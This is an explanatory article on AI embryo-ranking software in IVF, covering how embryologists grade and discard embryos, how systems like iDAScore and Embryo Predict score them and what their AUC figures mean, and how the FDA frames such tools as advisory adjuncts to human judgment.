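# AI as a second opinion in fertility treatment, and who makes the final decision

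## The decisions in an IVF cycle and the people who make them

In vitro fertilization (IVF) is a fertility treatment in which eggs are fertilized in a laboratory and a doctor places a resulting embryo in the womb some days later. One round of treatment, called a cycle, often produces several embryos, so somebody has to choose which to use first. Embryologists, the laboratory scientists who look after eggs, sperm and embryos, have traditionally made that choice, largely by eye. Companies and research groups have now built artificial intelligence (AI) systems that score each embryo from pictures. *Artificial intelligence in the in vitro fertilization laboratory* (2026), a committee opinion from the American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM), treats such a system as an adjunct that may help the laboratory pick the embryo likely to implant, and recommends that clinics proceed with caution.

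An AI adjunct of this kind is like a second opinion, in that it assesses the same case and the person deciding may accept or reject its assessment. The comparison holds only if that person has final authority, meaning that the clinic carries out their decision whatever the AI advises. In an IVF cycle, several people each have some of that authority, and some of their decisions are much easier to reverse than others.

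### Before there is an embryo

The patient's consent comes first. UK law requires it before a clinic may use anyone's eggs, sperm or embryos, according to *In vitro fertilisation (IVF)*, a patient guide from the national regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA). The fertility doctor then plans the cycle. According to *What happens in IVF?*, a patient page from the New Zealand clinic Fertility Associates, the plan covers the drugs and their doses, whether the laboratory will inject sperm into the eggs, how many embryos to transfer and at what stage of growth. The doctor therefore makes some decisions that seem to belong to the laboratory, and does so before any embryo exists.

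The next step is to stimulate the ovaries. Eggs mature in sacs in the ovary called follicles. Perhaps one or two follicles grow in a natural cycle, but a large dose of synthetic follicle-stimulating hormone makes many grow at once. Another drug is needed to stop the ovaries from releasing the eggs early, which would leave none to collect, as You and Your Hormones' *In vitro fertilisation treatment (IVF)* explains. The clinic monitors the patient's response with blood tests and ultrasound scans, and the doctor decides how to respond, though there are also AI tools that suggest doses. A mistake at this stage can ruin the whole cycle. The doctor can correct the plan in the next cycle, if the patient has the time and money for one. According to the HFEA, a typical cycle takes four to six weeks and costs an average of £5,000 privately in the UK.

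The doctor collects the eggs in a procedure that takes about half an hour, with the patient under sedation or general anesthetic. The embryologist then either mixes the eggs with sperm or, if sperm are few or swim poorly, injects a single sperm into each egg, a technique called intracytoplasmic sperm injection (ICSI). An egg that fails to fertilize cannot be used. At the fertilization check, the embryologist looks for two pronuclei, the separate packets of genetic material from egg and sperm, which confirm that fertilization went normally.

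### Reading a grade

The embryos then grow in an incubator. Some incubators have a built-in camera that takes frequent automatic photographs, which is called time-lapse imaging. In other laboratories, the embryologist takes the embryos out to look at them at set times. Clinics can transfer an embryo on day two or three, but most now wait, at least some of the time, until it becomes a blastocyst, an embryo with a fluid-filled cavity, about five to seven days after fertilization.

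Morphological grading is the embryologist's rating of an embryo by its appearance under the microscope. In the 1980s, according to one veteran's account in *The Istanbul consensus update* (Coticchio, Ahlström and colleagues, 2025), the scale ran "nice, very nice, or very very nice". The update contains the current recommendations of the European embryology society ESHRE and the international body Alpha Scientists in Reproductive Medicine. It recommends grading blastocysts with the Gardner system, which 63% of respondents to its survey of clinics already used.

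A Gardner grade has one number and two letters. Take an embryo graded 4AB.

The 4 describes expansion, on a scale from 1 to 6. At stage 1 the cavity fills less than half of the embryo, and at stage 3 it fills the embryo completely. At stage 4 the cavity has enlarged the whole embryo and stretched its shell thin, and at stage 6 the embryo has hatched out of the shell. Embryologists add letters only from stage 3 upward.

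The A describes the inner cell mass, the cluster of stem cells inside the blastocyst from which the fetus develops. *Effect of progesterone timing on live birth rates*, a 2026 trial that used the system, defines A as numerous tightly packed cells, B as several loosely grouped cells and C as very few cells. The final B describes the trophectoderm, the blastocyst's outer layer. *The ART of Embryo Selection*, a 2025 review, identifies the cells in this layer as precursors of the placenta. The B means that this embryo's outer layer has fewer cells and is looser than a layer graded A, which has many cells in a cohesive sheet.

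A 4AB is a good embryo, but the grade alone is not enough to tell whether it is better than a 4BA from the same patient. In most of the statistical analyses that Coticchio and colleagues reviewed, the trophectoderm letter was the strongest predictor of live birth, which favors the 4BA, but in at least one, the inner cell mass was more closely tied to implantation. They add that the inner cell mass can be hard to judge, depending on its position and shape, so A and B are difficult to tell apart in some blastocysts. Speed also matters, since blastocysts that form on day five do better on average than those that take until day six. Two competent embryologists could therefore rank the two embryos differently and both cite evidence.

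### Keeping and discarding

Coticchio and colleagues distinguish three activities that people conflate in everyday speech. Grading assigns each embryo a quality score. Ranking orders the usable embryos from most to least favorable for transfer. Selection uses the ranking and other factors to choose which embryo to transfer to the womb. The embryologist also decides whether each embryo is usable or should be discarded.

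For the patient, a mistake in deciding which embryos to discard matters most, because a discarded embryo can never be transferred. If the embryologist ranks an embryo fourth when it should have been first, it is frozen and the doctor can transfer it later. Laboratories differ on which embryos they keep. In the Istanbul survey, 44% of respondents treated a blastocyst with a C in its grade as unusable, while the rest were willing to use one. *Delayed blastulation and pregnancy outcomes in single frozen-thawed euploid blastocyst transfer* reports freezing blastocysts from stage 3 upward whatever their letter grades. The clinic in the progesterone trial froze only those graded 3BC or better, so it would not have frozen a 3CC. Coticchio and colleagues now advise that grade C embryos can be viable, since they produce healthy births, though at much lower rates. They reserve grade D for embryos with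 signs of degeneration or no distinct inner cell mass.

In *Discard or not discard, that is the question* (2023), Chiappetta, Innocenti and colleagues asked 117 European embryologists what they would do with borderline embryos. The answers did not match the likely clinical consequences, especially for patients with a poor outlook, and the researchers attributed part of the variation to the embryologists' mindset and clinical background. Patients with a poor outlook tend to have few embryos, so they stand to lose the most when a strict embryologist discards one.

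It is hard to know how many discarded embryos could have developed further, because clinics normally stop observing embryos once they discard them. *Developmental potential of clinically discarded human embryos and associated chromosomal analysis* reports that 253 of 1,649 discarded embryos (15.3%) became blastocysts when kept in culture. Many of the 1,649 had fertilized abnormally. Among those that had fertilized normally but were rejected for having too few cells or too many fragments, the figure was 22.6%. These results show that some discarded embryos can still develop, but a blastocyst is a long way from a birth, and the figures do not show that any of these embryos would have led to one.

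The laboratory director mostly sets the rules the embryologists work under, such as the grading conventions and the threshold for freezing. In *Analysis of embryo morphokinetics, multinucleation and cleavage anomalies using continuous time-lapse monitoring*, a study at the Cleveland Clinic, the director and two senior embryologists watched embryo videos together and agreed on guidelines before they assessed any separately. The laboratory also has to share some findings with the medical team. If a blastocyst appears to have two inner cell masses, a possible sign of identical twins, Coticchio and colleagues want the laboratory to tell the team so that the patient can have counseling before the transfer.

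Some patients also decide with their doctor to have PGT-A, a genetic test that checks whether an embryo is euploid, meaning it has the normal number of chromosomes. The embryologist takes a few cells from the trophectoderm and places them in a tube for analysis. Dirican (2026), in *Automation in the IVF laboratory in 2026*, considers this the laboratory task in which individual skill affects the outcome most directly. A clumsy biopsy can damage the embryo. If the cells don't get into the tube, the test gives no result, and the clinic may therefore discard a euploid embryo.

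### Why the order matters

Ranking embryos matters mainly because doctors don't transfer every good one at once. They used to transfer several more often than they do now, but transferring two raises the chance of twins, which carries health risks for the mother and children. The HFEA says it is normally best practice to freeze the remaining embryos. With single embryo transfer, someone must therefore decide which embryo to use first, and ASRM says the practice is driving the search for better selection methods. It also depends on good freezing, which is why Morbeck (2017), in *Blastocyst culture in the Era of PGS and FreezeAlls*, called frozen blastocysts "the currency of modern ART" (assisted reproductive technology).

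How much a better order can achieve is disputed. Dirican points out that when a patient has her frozen embryos transferred one at a time, ranking changes only the order of the transfers. She will eventually get to every viable embryo, so re-ordering cannot in principle change her total chance of a birth. It can only change how long she waits, how many transfers she goes through and perhaps how many miscarriages she has.

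Dirican's argument is sound for a patient who continues treatment, but Maresca, D'Amato and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial Intelligence in Embryo Selection* that couples often abandon treatment after one or more failures, for psychological, financial and other reasons. They conclude that the useful question is which embryo in one patient's group should be transferred first. A couple who will stop after two failed transfers will not use the embryo ranked third. Dirican's argument also doesn't cover discarding embryos. If a clinic lets a low score count toward discarding an embryo, the score does change the set of embryos available for transfer.

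For some patients, the ranking of embryos makes no difference because the laboratory has only as many embryos as the doctor is going to transfer. *Change in the Strategy of Embryo Selection with Time-Lapse System Implementation* covers 303 transfers at one center in 2020, and this was the case in 63 of them (20.8%).

### How far embryologists disagree

An AI score supplements the judgment of embryologists, which itself varies. Storr, Venetis and colleagues (2017), in *Inter-observer and intra-observer agreement between embryologists*, measured this variation in the choice of one day-five embryo for single embryo transfer. According to Dirican's review, which uses the study as a baseline for judging any automated alternative, ten experienced embryologists each chose one embryo in each of 100 cases, and all ten agreed in only half of them.

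Storr and colleagues called the agreement generally good, although not optimal, which is compatible with that figure because unanimity among ten people is a strict test. Suppose each embryologist independently picked the group's favorite embryo with the same probability p in every case. All ten would pick it with probability p¹⁰, which equals one half when p is about 0.93. An embryologist who picks the favorite 93% of the time is not choosing at random. Real cases surely vary more, with an obvious leader in some sets of embryos and two or three near-equals in others. Disagreement over near-equals probably makes little difference to the patient.

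Embryologists can agree more easily on when a cell divided than on whether a sheet of cells is cohesive or loose. In *Morphology vs morphokinetics*, two embryologists recorded when 99 transferred embryos reached each stage of development, and their agreement averaged 0.934 on a scale where 1 is perfect. ASRM reports that the grades embryologists give vary widely, and Dirican cites a larger multicenter study in which focused training only partly improved agreement between clinics.

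Embryologists can also agree and still be wrong, and they get poor feedback on whether they were right. *IVF treatment*, a page for patients from the London hospital Guy's and St Thomas', gives the chance of a clinical pregnancy (one confirmed by a fetal heartbeat on an ultrasound scan) as one in two for women under 35 who have a blastocyst transferred. Even a well-chosen embryo therefore often fails, and when it does, nobody learns whether the second choice would have succeeded if it had been transferred that month instead. This is true whether the embryologist followed an AI score or overruled it.

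### Who decides and who answers

The doctor transfers the embryo at the end of the cycle and, according to Dirican, bears clinical and legal responsibility for the whole cycle. Doctors have used decision aids such as automated follicle counts and dosing algorithms for two decades. Dirican summarizes that arrangement as "the tool advises, the clinician decides, and the responsibility is unambiguous". He thinks the more ambitious laboratory systems are drifting from advising toward acting.

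Embryo ranking also divides the roles differently. The embryologist sees and checks the AI's score, and the embryologist's preference largely determines which embryo is thawed. The doctor responsible for the cycle may see only the result, and the patient, who has to consent, may see even less. Clinics and professional bodies still describe embryo ranking the same way they describe the doctor's own tools, saying that the software advises and a human makes the decision and is responsible for the outcome.

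## How an AI system scores an embryo

Embryo-ranking software usually gives the embryologist one number per embryo. The commercial system Embryo Predict calculates that number from a single microscope picture, while iDAScore, also commercial, uses a video of the embryo's whole time in the incubator. Both use neural networks, which are programs with very many internal weights. During training, a computer adjusts the weights over thousands of past examples until the output comes close to the known answers.

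### Embryo Predict: one picture

The American company Alife Health makes Embryo Predict, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2026) cleared for sale in May 2026. The FDA also published a summary of its design. The embryologist first decides which blastocysts are suitable for transfer and photographs them on day five, six or seven, before any biopsy or freezing. A quality-control network then converts each picture to a standard size and format, and a second network crops it to the embryo and evens out the brightness. Six more networks together produce an image score.

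The last step is a logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted inputs and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. In its standard form, it would look like this:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = a + b₁ × image score + b₂ × age + b₃ × donor egg + b₄ × day of culture

The weights (the b's) come from past cases. A patient's age and the source of the eggs are normally the same for all her embryos, so they raise or lower all the scores together without changing their order. Only the image score and the day of culture affect how her embryos rank.

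A score of 0.7 does not mean a 70% chance of pregnancy. The FDA summary describes the score as "not a direct prediction of clinical pregnancy", although pregnancy rates generally rose with the score when Alife tested it on data from outside clinics.

### iDAScore: a whole video

iDAScore comes from Vitrolife, which also makes the time-lapse incubators that record the videos. The company's researchers describe version 1 in Berntsen, Rimestad and colleagues (2022), *Robust and generalizable embryo selection based on artificial intelligence*. The software takes 128 frames, one for each hour from 12 to 140 hours after insemination. It passes them through a type of network that other researchers had developed for recognizing actions in video. This network picks up patterns across time as well as within each frame, so a pattern can be an event, such as a cell dividing, as well as a shape. A further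 network combines these patterns in sequence and gives a value between 0 and 1 for the chance of a fetal heartbeat, which the software stretches to a scale from 1.0 to 9.9. Nobody enters the patient's age or the embryologist's grade.

Vitrolife trained and tested version 1 on 115,832 embryos from 18 clinics. Doctors had transferred only 14,644 of them, of which 4,337 led to a heartbeat and 10,307 did not. The other 101,188 had been discarded, and the developers labeled them all as failures. They trained the network on a mix of 50% successes, 10% failed transfers and 40% discarded embryos, so four in five of the "failures" it learned from had never been transferred.

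*Development and validation of deep learning based embryo selection* (Lassen, Kragh and colleagues, 2023) describes version 2, which draws on 181,428 embryos from 22 clinics. Its developers adjusted the output to match observed pregnancy rates, which ran from about 6% for the lowest-scoring blastocysts to 65% for the highest. They then converted the result back to the 1.0 to 9.9 scale because the percentages were averages over all kinds of patients, and they did not want anyone to mistake them for one patient's own chances.

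### What an AUC of 0.7 is worth

Developers usually report accuracy as the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

Suppose a clinic has transferred five embryos. Two led to a heartbeat, and the model had scored them 9.1 and 6.0. The other three failed, with scores of 8.2, 6.5 and 5.0. There are six ways to pair a success with a failure. The 9.1 is higher than all three failures' scores, but the 6.0 is higher only than the 5.0, so the success has the higher score in four of the six pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.67. Version 1 of iDAScore had the same AUC on transferred embryos, and version 2 reached 0.71 on blastocysts.

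Suppose a patient has three embryos, exactly one of which would lead to a pregnancy. Picking at random finds it one time in three. If an AUC of 0.7 holds among her own embryos, and the scores of good and bad embryos follow bell curves of equal width, the right embryo gets the top score about 56% of the time. This is much better than chance, but a wrong embryo still ranks first about 44% of the time.

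Without the AI, a clinic would rely on an embryologist's ranking, which is also better than chance. Cimadomo, Chiappetta and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automation in IVF*, tested version 1 at a clinic in Rome that had no part in training it. Its AUC for live birth was 0.66 across 808 transfers of euploid embryos. They call this comparable to the embryologists' performance.

### Embryos without outcomes

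The AUC of 0.67 covers transferred embryos only. It rose to 0.95 when Berntsen and colleagues included the discarded embryos in the test. Embryos that stopped growing early are easy to tell from good blastocysts, and the researchers counted every discarded embryo as a failure. The higher figure therefore largely measures how well the software reproduces embryologists' decisions to discard, some of which may have been wrong. Berntsen and colleagues say the lower figure is the relevant one for a clinic where embryologists pick out the transferable embryos first.

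The missing outcomes also distort comparisons between software and people. In *Embryo selection with artificial intelligence*, Kragh and Karstoft (2021) simulated two models that each had an AUC of 0.76. They let the first model choose which embryos to transfer, as embryologists do in real clinics, and then recalculated both AUCs using only the transferred embryos. The first model's AUC fell to 0.59, while the second's was still 0.74 when the two sets of scores were only weakly related. The first model had already removed the embryos it rated badly, so its scores for the rest varied too little to separate them well. A study of past transfers can make software look better than embryologists for the same reason, and Kragh and Karstoft conclude that only randomized trials give a fair comparison.

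An embryologist most needs to know how well the software ranks one patient's embryos, but this is hard to measure because few patients have several embryos with known outcomes. Lassen and colleagues found that, in cycles with at least one success, the top-scoring embryo was a success 83% to 86% of the time, depending on the patient's age group. But they had again counted discarded embryos as failures, so many of the embryos ranked against the successful ones were of poor quality and easier to rank lower.

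### Scores that reflect the patient's age

A model can reach a respectable AUC without ranking any patient's embryos. Suppose 50 of 100 transfers to women aged 30 succeed, and 15 of 100 transfers to women aged 42 succeed. A model that gives every embryo from the younger women the same high score and every embryo from the older women the same low score has an AUC of 0.70, counting ties as half. It uses only the woman's age, so all of a patient's embryos get the same score.

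For this reason Lassen and colleagues advise against using age as an input. Johansen, Parner and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing performance between clinics of an embryo evaluation algorithm*, add that no study has shown that including age improves the choice among embryos from one cycle. Including it may even make the choice worse. Erlich, Ben-Meir and colleagues (2021), in *Solving the "right" problems for effective machine learning driven in vitro fertilization*, found that clinical information made a model better at predicting implantation but worse at ranking the embryos from one cycle.

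Age still affects the score indirectly when it is left out, because older patients' embryos look worse on average. Cimadomo and colleagues found that iDAScore values fell slightly with the patient's age, and *Application of a methodological framework for the development and multicenter validation* (2025) reports the same pattern for egg age. But age cannot explain most of iDAScore's performance, because version 1 still had AUCs between 0.63 and 0.69 within separate age groups.

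Embryo Predict uses age, which may account for some of its AUC of about 0.72. Alife also ran a study with simulated patients, each represented by a set of embryos matched for age and some other characteristics. The software's first choices had led to pregnancy 62.3% of the time, compared with 61.0% for embryologists' choices and 62.6% for all the embryos in the pool. On those figures, neither the software nor the embryologists did noticeably better than picking at random.

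### From one clinic to another

Software trained on data from some clinics may work less well in others. Berntsen and colleagues tested this by repeatedly training a model without one clinic's data and then testing it on that clinic. The AUCs ranged from 0.60 to 0.75. Johansen and colleagues found AUCs from 0.58 to 0.69 at four clinics outside the training data, and adjusting for the patients' ages removed only 16% of the variance between clinics.

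Equipment is one possible cause. *A brief history of artificial intelligence embryo selection* (Lee, Natalwala and colleagues, 2023) describes a study of another model in 11 clinics, in which a low-quality microscope at one clinic eliminated the expected gain in pregnancy rate. It also lists culture conditions, the fluid in which the embryos grow, the patient population and the hormone treatment as possible causes. For Embryo Predict, the AUC was 0.72 with one brand of camera, 0.74 with one brand of microscope and 0.81 with images from Vitrolife's incubator, but the last figure is based on 23 patients.

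A low AUC can result from the embryos being compared rather than from a failure of the software to adapt. In a clinic with mostly young patients, nearly all the transferred embryos may be excellent and so hard to tell apart by any method. Genetic testing can have a similar effect. Version 2 of iDAScore had an AUC of only 0.516 at the one clinic that routinely tested embryos and transferred only euploid ones, though it distinguished euploid from aneuploid embryos there with an AUC of 0.68. This suggests that the score partly reflects visible signs of chromosome problems, which are of little use once a test has ruled those problems out. The Rome result, an AUC of 0.66 for version 1 among euploid embryos, conflicts with this explanation, so the question remains open.

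*Moving from subjectivity to standardization* (2026) points out that embryologists learn from their colleagues and from the embryos in one laboratory, so their grades may not carry over to another either. A clinic can at least test software on its own past cases before relying on it, as Lee and colleagues recommend.

### A number without reasons

An embryologist using iDAScore sees a number from 1.0 to 9.9 beside each embryo. According to Selntigia, Maresca and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning Models*, the features behind the number are not fully known, and outsiders cannot evaluate the system because Vitrolife has not disclosed full details of its design and training data. Embryo Predict is slightly more open because its logistic regression has definite weights for age and day of culture, but those weights don't explain why its six networks gave one picture a lower image score than another.

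Suppose the software ranks a 4BB embryo above a 4AA. The 4AA's low score could be due to an abnormal cell division on day two that the embryologist overlooked, or to debris in the image. The embryologist could check the video if the software gave a reason for the score. Without one, they can look at the embryo again, but they will probably see the same good embryo they graded the first time.

Lee and colleagues argue for systems that people can check, and sort existing ones by how checkable they are. Embryologists traditionally record each embryo's features, then rank the embryos. A "black-box" system goes directly from images to a score. A "matte-box" system records recognizable features but ranks the embryos with a method nobody can follow. A "glass-box" system records such features and ranks the embryos with a method people can inspect, such as logistic regression or a decision tree. One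 glass-box system sorts embryos into five groups by how long they spend at the two-cell and three-cell stages. An embryologist who doubts the result can check it by timing the divisions on the video.

Their other argument is about hidden bias. Some studies have found that male and female embryos develop slightly differently, so a black-box system could favor one sex for a long time before anyone noticed. The feature responsible would be easier to find in a glass-box system.

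The usual reply is that accuracy matters more, since patients are better off with a black-box system if it finds the right embryo more often. Lee and colleagues accept that such systems are more consistent than embryologists. The central question is whether images contain useful information beyond the features people can name and measure. Lassen and colleagues have some evidence that they do. On the same 1,175 transferred blastocysts, version 2 of iDAScore had an AUC of 0.694, against 0.645 for KIDScore D5, an older Vitrolife model that uses features embryologists record by hand. *Evaluating the concordance between AI-based and conventional embryo selection* (2026) reports that a model using single images beat embryologists at picking which of two blastocysts had led to a pregnancy.

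Both results come from past transfers, so the problem that Kragh and Karstoft simulated applies. Embryologists had already chosen these embryos by visible features, and some clinics that supplied data for version 1 had chosen them with KIDScore itself. This selection would make the older methods look worse than they are. On day-three embryos, version 2 did no better than the equivalent hand-recorded model (0.608 against 0.610). Lee and colleagues also cite a comparison of 12 methods for predicting whether a blastocyst is euploid, in which plain logistic regression did best. ASRM notes that the largest randomized trial of iDAScore did not show that it was noninferior to standard grading. The case for giving up interpretability for accuracy is weak so far.

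Even if an AI system's scores were clearly more accurate, an embryologist with the final say would still have to decide which ones to doubt. Average accuracy over thousands of embryos is little help with that.

Some developers try to explain a black-box score after the fact. Berntsen and colleagues showed that iDAScore gives lower scores to embryos in which a cell split directly into three or more cells, and higher scores to fast-growing embryos with good grades, although nobody had trained it on those features. This is reassuring about the model as a whole, but it does not explain the score of any one embryo. Heat maps are meant to explain individual scores by highlighting the parts of an image that most affected the output. In *Investigating discrepancies in accuracy, agreement and interpretability for single-frame embryo classification tasks* (2026), embryologists reviewed heat maps from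 models that identify an embryo's stage of development. The study found that a model could be accurate even when its heat map did not highlight biologically meaningful areas. A sensible-looking heat map is therefore poor evidence that a score is right, and a score can be right even if its heat map looks odd.

### General-purpose chatbots

Anyone can upload a picture of an embryo to a chatbot and get an assessment with reasons in ordinary words. Nicholson (2026), in *AI in Embryology*, reports a test that Arth Ladva of the Indian clinic chain Oasis Fertility presented at the 2026 congress of the European society ESHRE. The researchers gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok blastocyst images from 151 single embryo transfers and asked them to predict live birth from the image alone. The AUCs ranged from 0.52 to 0.64. Gemini was right most often, in 64.9% of cases, and Grok was wrong in 60.9%.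 Most errors were predictions of failure for embryos that led to a birth. The chatbots' assessments also agreed poorly with embryologists' Gardner grades, so a chatbot's description of an embryo is not a dependable check on its score.

Nicholson gives no version numbers for the chatbots, and the study's title refers to free-access platforms, so the results may not hold for the strongest current models. With 151 transfers, each AUC is uncertain by roughly 0.1 in either direction, so the best of the four could be as good as iDAScore at one of its weaker clinics, or little better than guessing. For a patient who uploads a picture of her own embryo, the pessimism is probably the greater concern, because it could discourage her from using an embryo that would have led to a birth.

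## How regulators and professional bodies define the AI as advisory

Companies need the FDA's permission to sell embryo-ranking software in the United States, and that permission includes a statement of what the product is for. The FDA has permitted Eeva, CHLOE BLAST and Embryo Predict each to provide "adjunctive information", meaning information that supplements an embryologist's own assessment and does not replace it. The software's advisory role is therefore part of its legal description. The wording dates from a 2012 application for a much simpler system than today's neural networks.

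### Eeva, the first of its class

Auxogyn, a Californian company, applied to the FDA in August 2012 to sell the Eeva System, using the De Novo route for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. The FDA granted the request and created a device class, 21 CFR 884.6195, for systems that analyze microscope images of embryos to help choose which to transfer.

Eeva's cameras photographed embryos in the incubator every five minutes for up to three days. The software measured the time between each embryo's first and second cell divisions, and between its second and third. Eeva rated the embryo's chance of becoming a blastocyst "High" if both times fell within set ranges and "Low" otherwise. Eeva was meant for clinics that transferred embryos on day three, before anyone could see which ones would become blastocysts.

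The FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Eeva™ System* requires embryologists to grade embryos by eye before using Eeva, and to use it only on those they grade good or fair. They must also decide which embryos to freeze based only on their own grades.

The main study shows why the rule about freezing matters. Five embryologists predicted which embryos from 54 patients would become blastocysts, first from the grades and then with Eeva's results added. With Eeva, the share of failing embryos they correctly identified rose from 39% to 76%, but the share of future blastocysts they correctly identified fell from 72% to 45%. A clinic that discarded embryos based on the predictions made with Eeva would have thrown away many usable ones.

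The FDA accepted the trade-off because it treated the embryologist's own assessment as protection against the device's errors. If Eeva wrongly rates a good-looking embryo "Low", the embryologist will probably freeze it anyway, and the patient can use it later. If Eeva wrongly rates an embryo "High", the embryologist has at least confirmed that it looks suitable for transfer. This reasoning is reasonable as long as the embryologist actually makes their own assessment.

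The study did not test how embryologists weigh the software's advice against their own judgment. When given Eeva's results, they had to follow set recommendations for combining them with the grades to make a prediction, so the study mostly measured how well those recommendations worked. The embryologists also worked from other people's written grades instead of assessing the embryos themselves.

The results were weakest for the embryos that a clinic would be most likely to transfer. Overall, when embryologists used Eeva, the odds of becoming a blastocyst were about 2.6 times as high for embryos they predicted would succeed as for the others, compared with about 1.7 times without Eeva. Among each embryologist's top two embryos from each patient, the figure with Eeva was 2.3, but the margin of error ran from 0.67 to 7.57, a range that includes 1, the value at which the predictions would be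 worthless. The FDA concluded that the study had not established a benefit for these embryos. It also required a notice telling users that nobody had evaluated Eeva's value for predicting implantation or live birth.

### From Eeva to neural networks

Later products could take an easier route, 510(k), in which a company shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, called the predicate. Fairtility, an Israeli company, used Eeva as the predicate for CHLOE BLAST, which the FDA cleared in August 2025. CHLOE BLAST uses a neural network to analyze time-lapse video up to day three and scores each embryo's chance of becoming a blastocyst.

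According to the FDA documents reproduced in *CHLOE BLAST*, a page from the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, embryologists should use the score only after grading the embryos independently. In the supporting study, which resembled Eeva's, five embryologists predicted whether 703 embryos from 59 women would become blastocysts. They first used the grades and the woman's age, then repeated the predictions at least two weeks later with the score as well. The score helped them identify more of the good- or fair-looking embryos that would fail (44%, up from 25%), but the share of future blastocysts they identified fell slightly, from 89% to 85%. No clinic used the score to treat these patients.

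CHLOE BLAST's AUC for predicting blastocysts was 0.88 across all embryos in a separate test, but only 0.74 among those graded good or fair. The lower figure is the relevant one because the FDA cleared the software for choosing among embryos that an embryologist already considers suitable.

In its press release, Fairtility called the product the first and only FDA-cleared machine-learning decision support software for embryo assessment, and promised more objective and consistent evaluations. The clearance covers only choosing embryos for transfer on day three, using images from one version of one incubator. A clinic that waits until day five can see which embryos have become blastocysts, so it has little use for a prediction of which ones will.

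Alife Health's Embryo Predict, cleared in May 2026, used Eeva as its predicate, although the two products have little in common technically. Eeva timed early cell divisions, while Embryo Predict scores a single picture of a blastocyst. The FDA acknowledged these differences but found that both products had the same intended use, to provide adjunctive information that helps an embryologist select embryos for transfer. Their shared advisory role is therefore a large part of why they were legally equivalent.

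Alife repeated Eeva's study and also ran a randomized trial with pregnancy as the outcome. However, according to the FDA summary, the data do not support a claim of better pregnancy outcomes than standard care.

### What the label achieves

Under the three products' labels (the official instructions and conditions for each device), the embryologist first decides which embryos are suitable, and the software then helps to choose among them. This order gives patients some protection against the most serious mistake, discarding a viable embryo because of a low score.

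The protection is weaker for ranking, because none of the three clearances requires the embryologist to name a first choice before seeing the scores. Suppose a patient has four blastocysts and the embryologist grades all of them 4BB, then opens Embryo Predict and picks the one with the highest score. This follows the label, because the embryologist first judged all four suitable. But the score was the only basis for choosing among them, so it was not a second opinion on the ranking.

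The advisory role also reduces the evidence a company needs. Every product in the class must meet a set of requirements, called special controls, unless they are irrelevant to its design. One control requires clinical testing to show that the device can predict embryo development, but none requires evidence that using the device leads to more pregnancies or births. The FDA would presumably have wanted stronger evidence if the software chose embryos by itself, because it could not have counted on an embryologist to limit the damage from the software's errors.

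The lower standard can be defended because adding information to a competent person's judgment is usually less risky than replacing it, and because trials with pregnancy as the outcome are slow. Alife developed its software with data from 2015 to 2020, ran its randomized trial from 2022 to 2024 and received clearance in 2026. If every update needed such a trial, clinics would always be using old software. But this argument also depends on embryologists continuing to assess the embryos themselves.

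The special controls do little to ensure that embryologists grade before seeing the score. Companies must supply instructions, warnings and details of any training users need, but they do not have to measure how often embryologists grade first or follow the score, or whether they catch its mistakes. The FDA mostly regulates what companies sell and what they claim for it, and leaves clinical practice to the clinics. An embryologist who looked at the score first and then recorded a matching grade would be ignoring CHLOE BLAST's instructions, but the FDA would be unlikely to find out.

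Companies have to report harm from their devices, but a bad ranking is hard to recognize as harm. Eeva's study recorded six adverse events related to the device. In five, embryos were damaged during handling, and in the sixth, an embryo was lost when staff changed a dish. Laboratory staff can see accidents like these, but if the software ranks the wrong embryo first, the result is a failed transfer, and many transfers of well-chosen embryos fail too.

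The FDA summary for Embryo Predict includes a warning that the results may not reflect how it performs in community clinics across the United States, because the company did not evaluate it with embryologists who had a range of experience. An experienced embryologist may notice a nonsensical score that a new one would miss, but the label gives both the same role.

### Whether a clinician can check the advice

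The FDA defines human review more strictly, but uses it for a different purpose. In 2016 the US Congress decided that some software that advises clinicians is not a medical device, so the FDA does not regulate it as one. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance the FDA issued in January, explains which software this covers. The 2022 version had drawn criticism, according to *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a summary by the law firm Covington.

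Software must meet four criteria to qualify for the exemption. It must not analyze medical images or signals, such as the electrical trace of a heartbeat. It must work with ordinary medical information, such as a diagnosis or a single blood test result. It must support or provide recommendations to a health professional. And it must let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so they do not rely mainly on the software.

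The FDA (2026) recommends several ways of meeting the last criterion. The company should explain in plain language what information the software needs, how the company developed it and how well it performed in tests. The software should also show the professional relevant facts about the patient, including anything missing from the record. In one of the FDA's examples, software that lists treatments for kidney failure qualifies because it identifies the medical guidelines behind the list and shows how the patient meets their criteria.

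Another example is software that recommends what to do after a mammogram, the X-ray used to screen for breast cancer. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, but it fails because, according to the FDA, doctors cannot independently review the basis for its advice. They cannot tell exactly what information it takes from the patient's record, whether the training and test data were properly separate, or which factors most influenced a recommendation.

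Embryo-ranking software fails the first criterion because it analyzes images, so it is a medical device. Even a "glass-box" system, which ranks embryos by features and rules that people can inspect, would need the FDA's permission if it measured those features from pictures. A system like iDAScore would probably fail the fourth criterion too, because it gives the embryologist a score without the reasons for it.

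The FDA has described in some detail what a professional needs to check software's advice, but it uses that description to decide which software it does not regulate as a device. For software that does count as a device, the special controls require testing and a summary of the results, but they do not require that an embryologist be able to find out why one embryo scored higher than another. The FDA's review partly makes up for this, because the agency has looked at evidence that the embryologist could not easily collect. But that evidence is about average performance, and the embryologist has to decide whether to trust the score for a particular embryo.

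The FDA's guidance also discusses automation bias, which can lead users to follow incorrect advice or fail to act because the software gave no prompt. The FDA considers the bias worse in urgent situations, when there is no time to think about other information, so it does not exempt software for time-critical decisions. Ranking embryos is rarely that urgent, particularly when they are frozen, so an embryologist usually has time to question a score but little information with which to judge it.

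Software that suggests hormone doses is harder to classify. A tool that used only a patient's age, weight and a single hormone test would not be analyzing images. But a tool that used the repeated blood tests taken during IVF might be analyzing a signal, because the FDA treats a series of measurements over time as a signal in at least some of its examples. A tool that gives one specific dose might also count as directing treatment. The FDA does not intend to enforce its rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, but doctors often have several reasonable doses to choose from.

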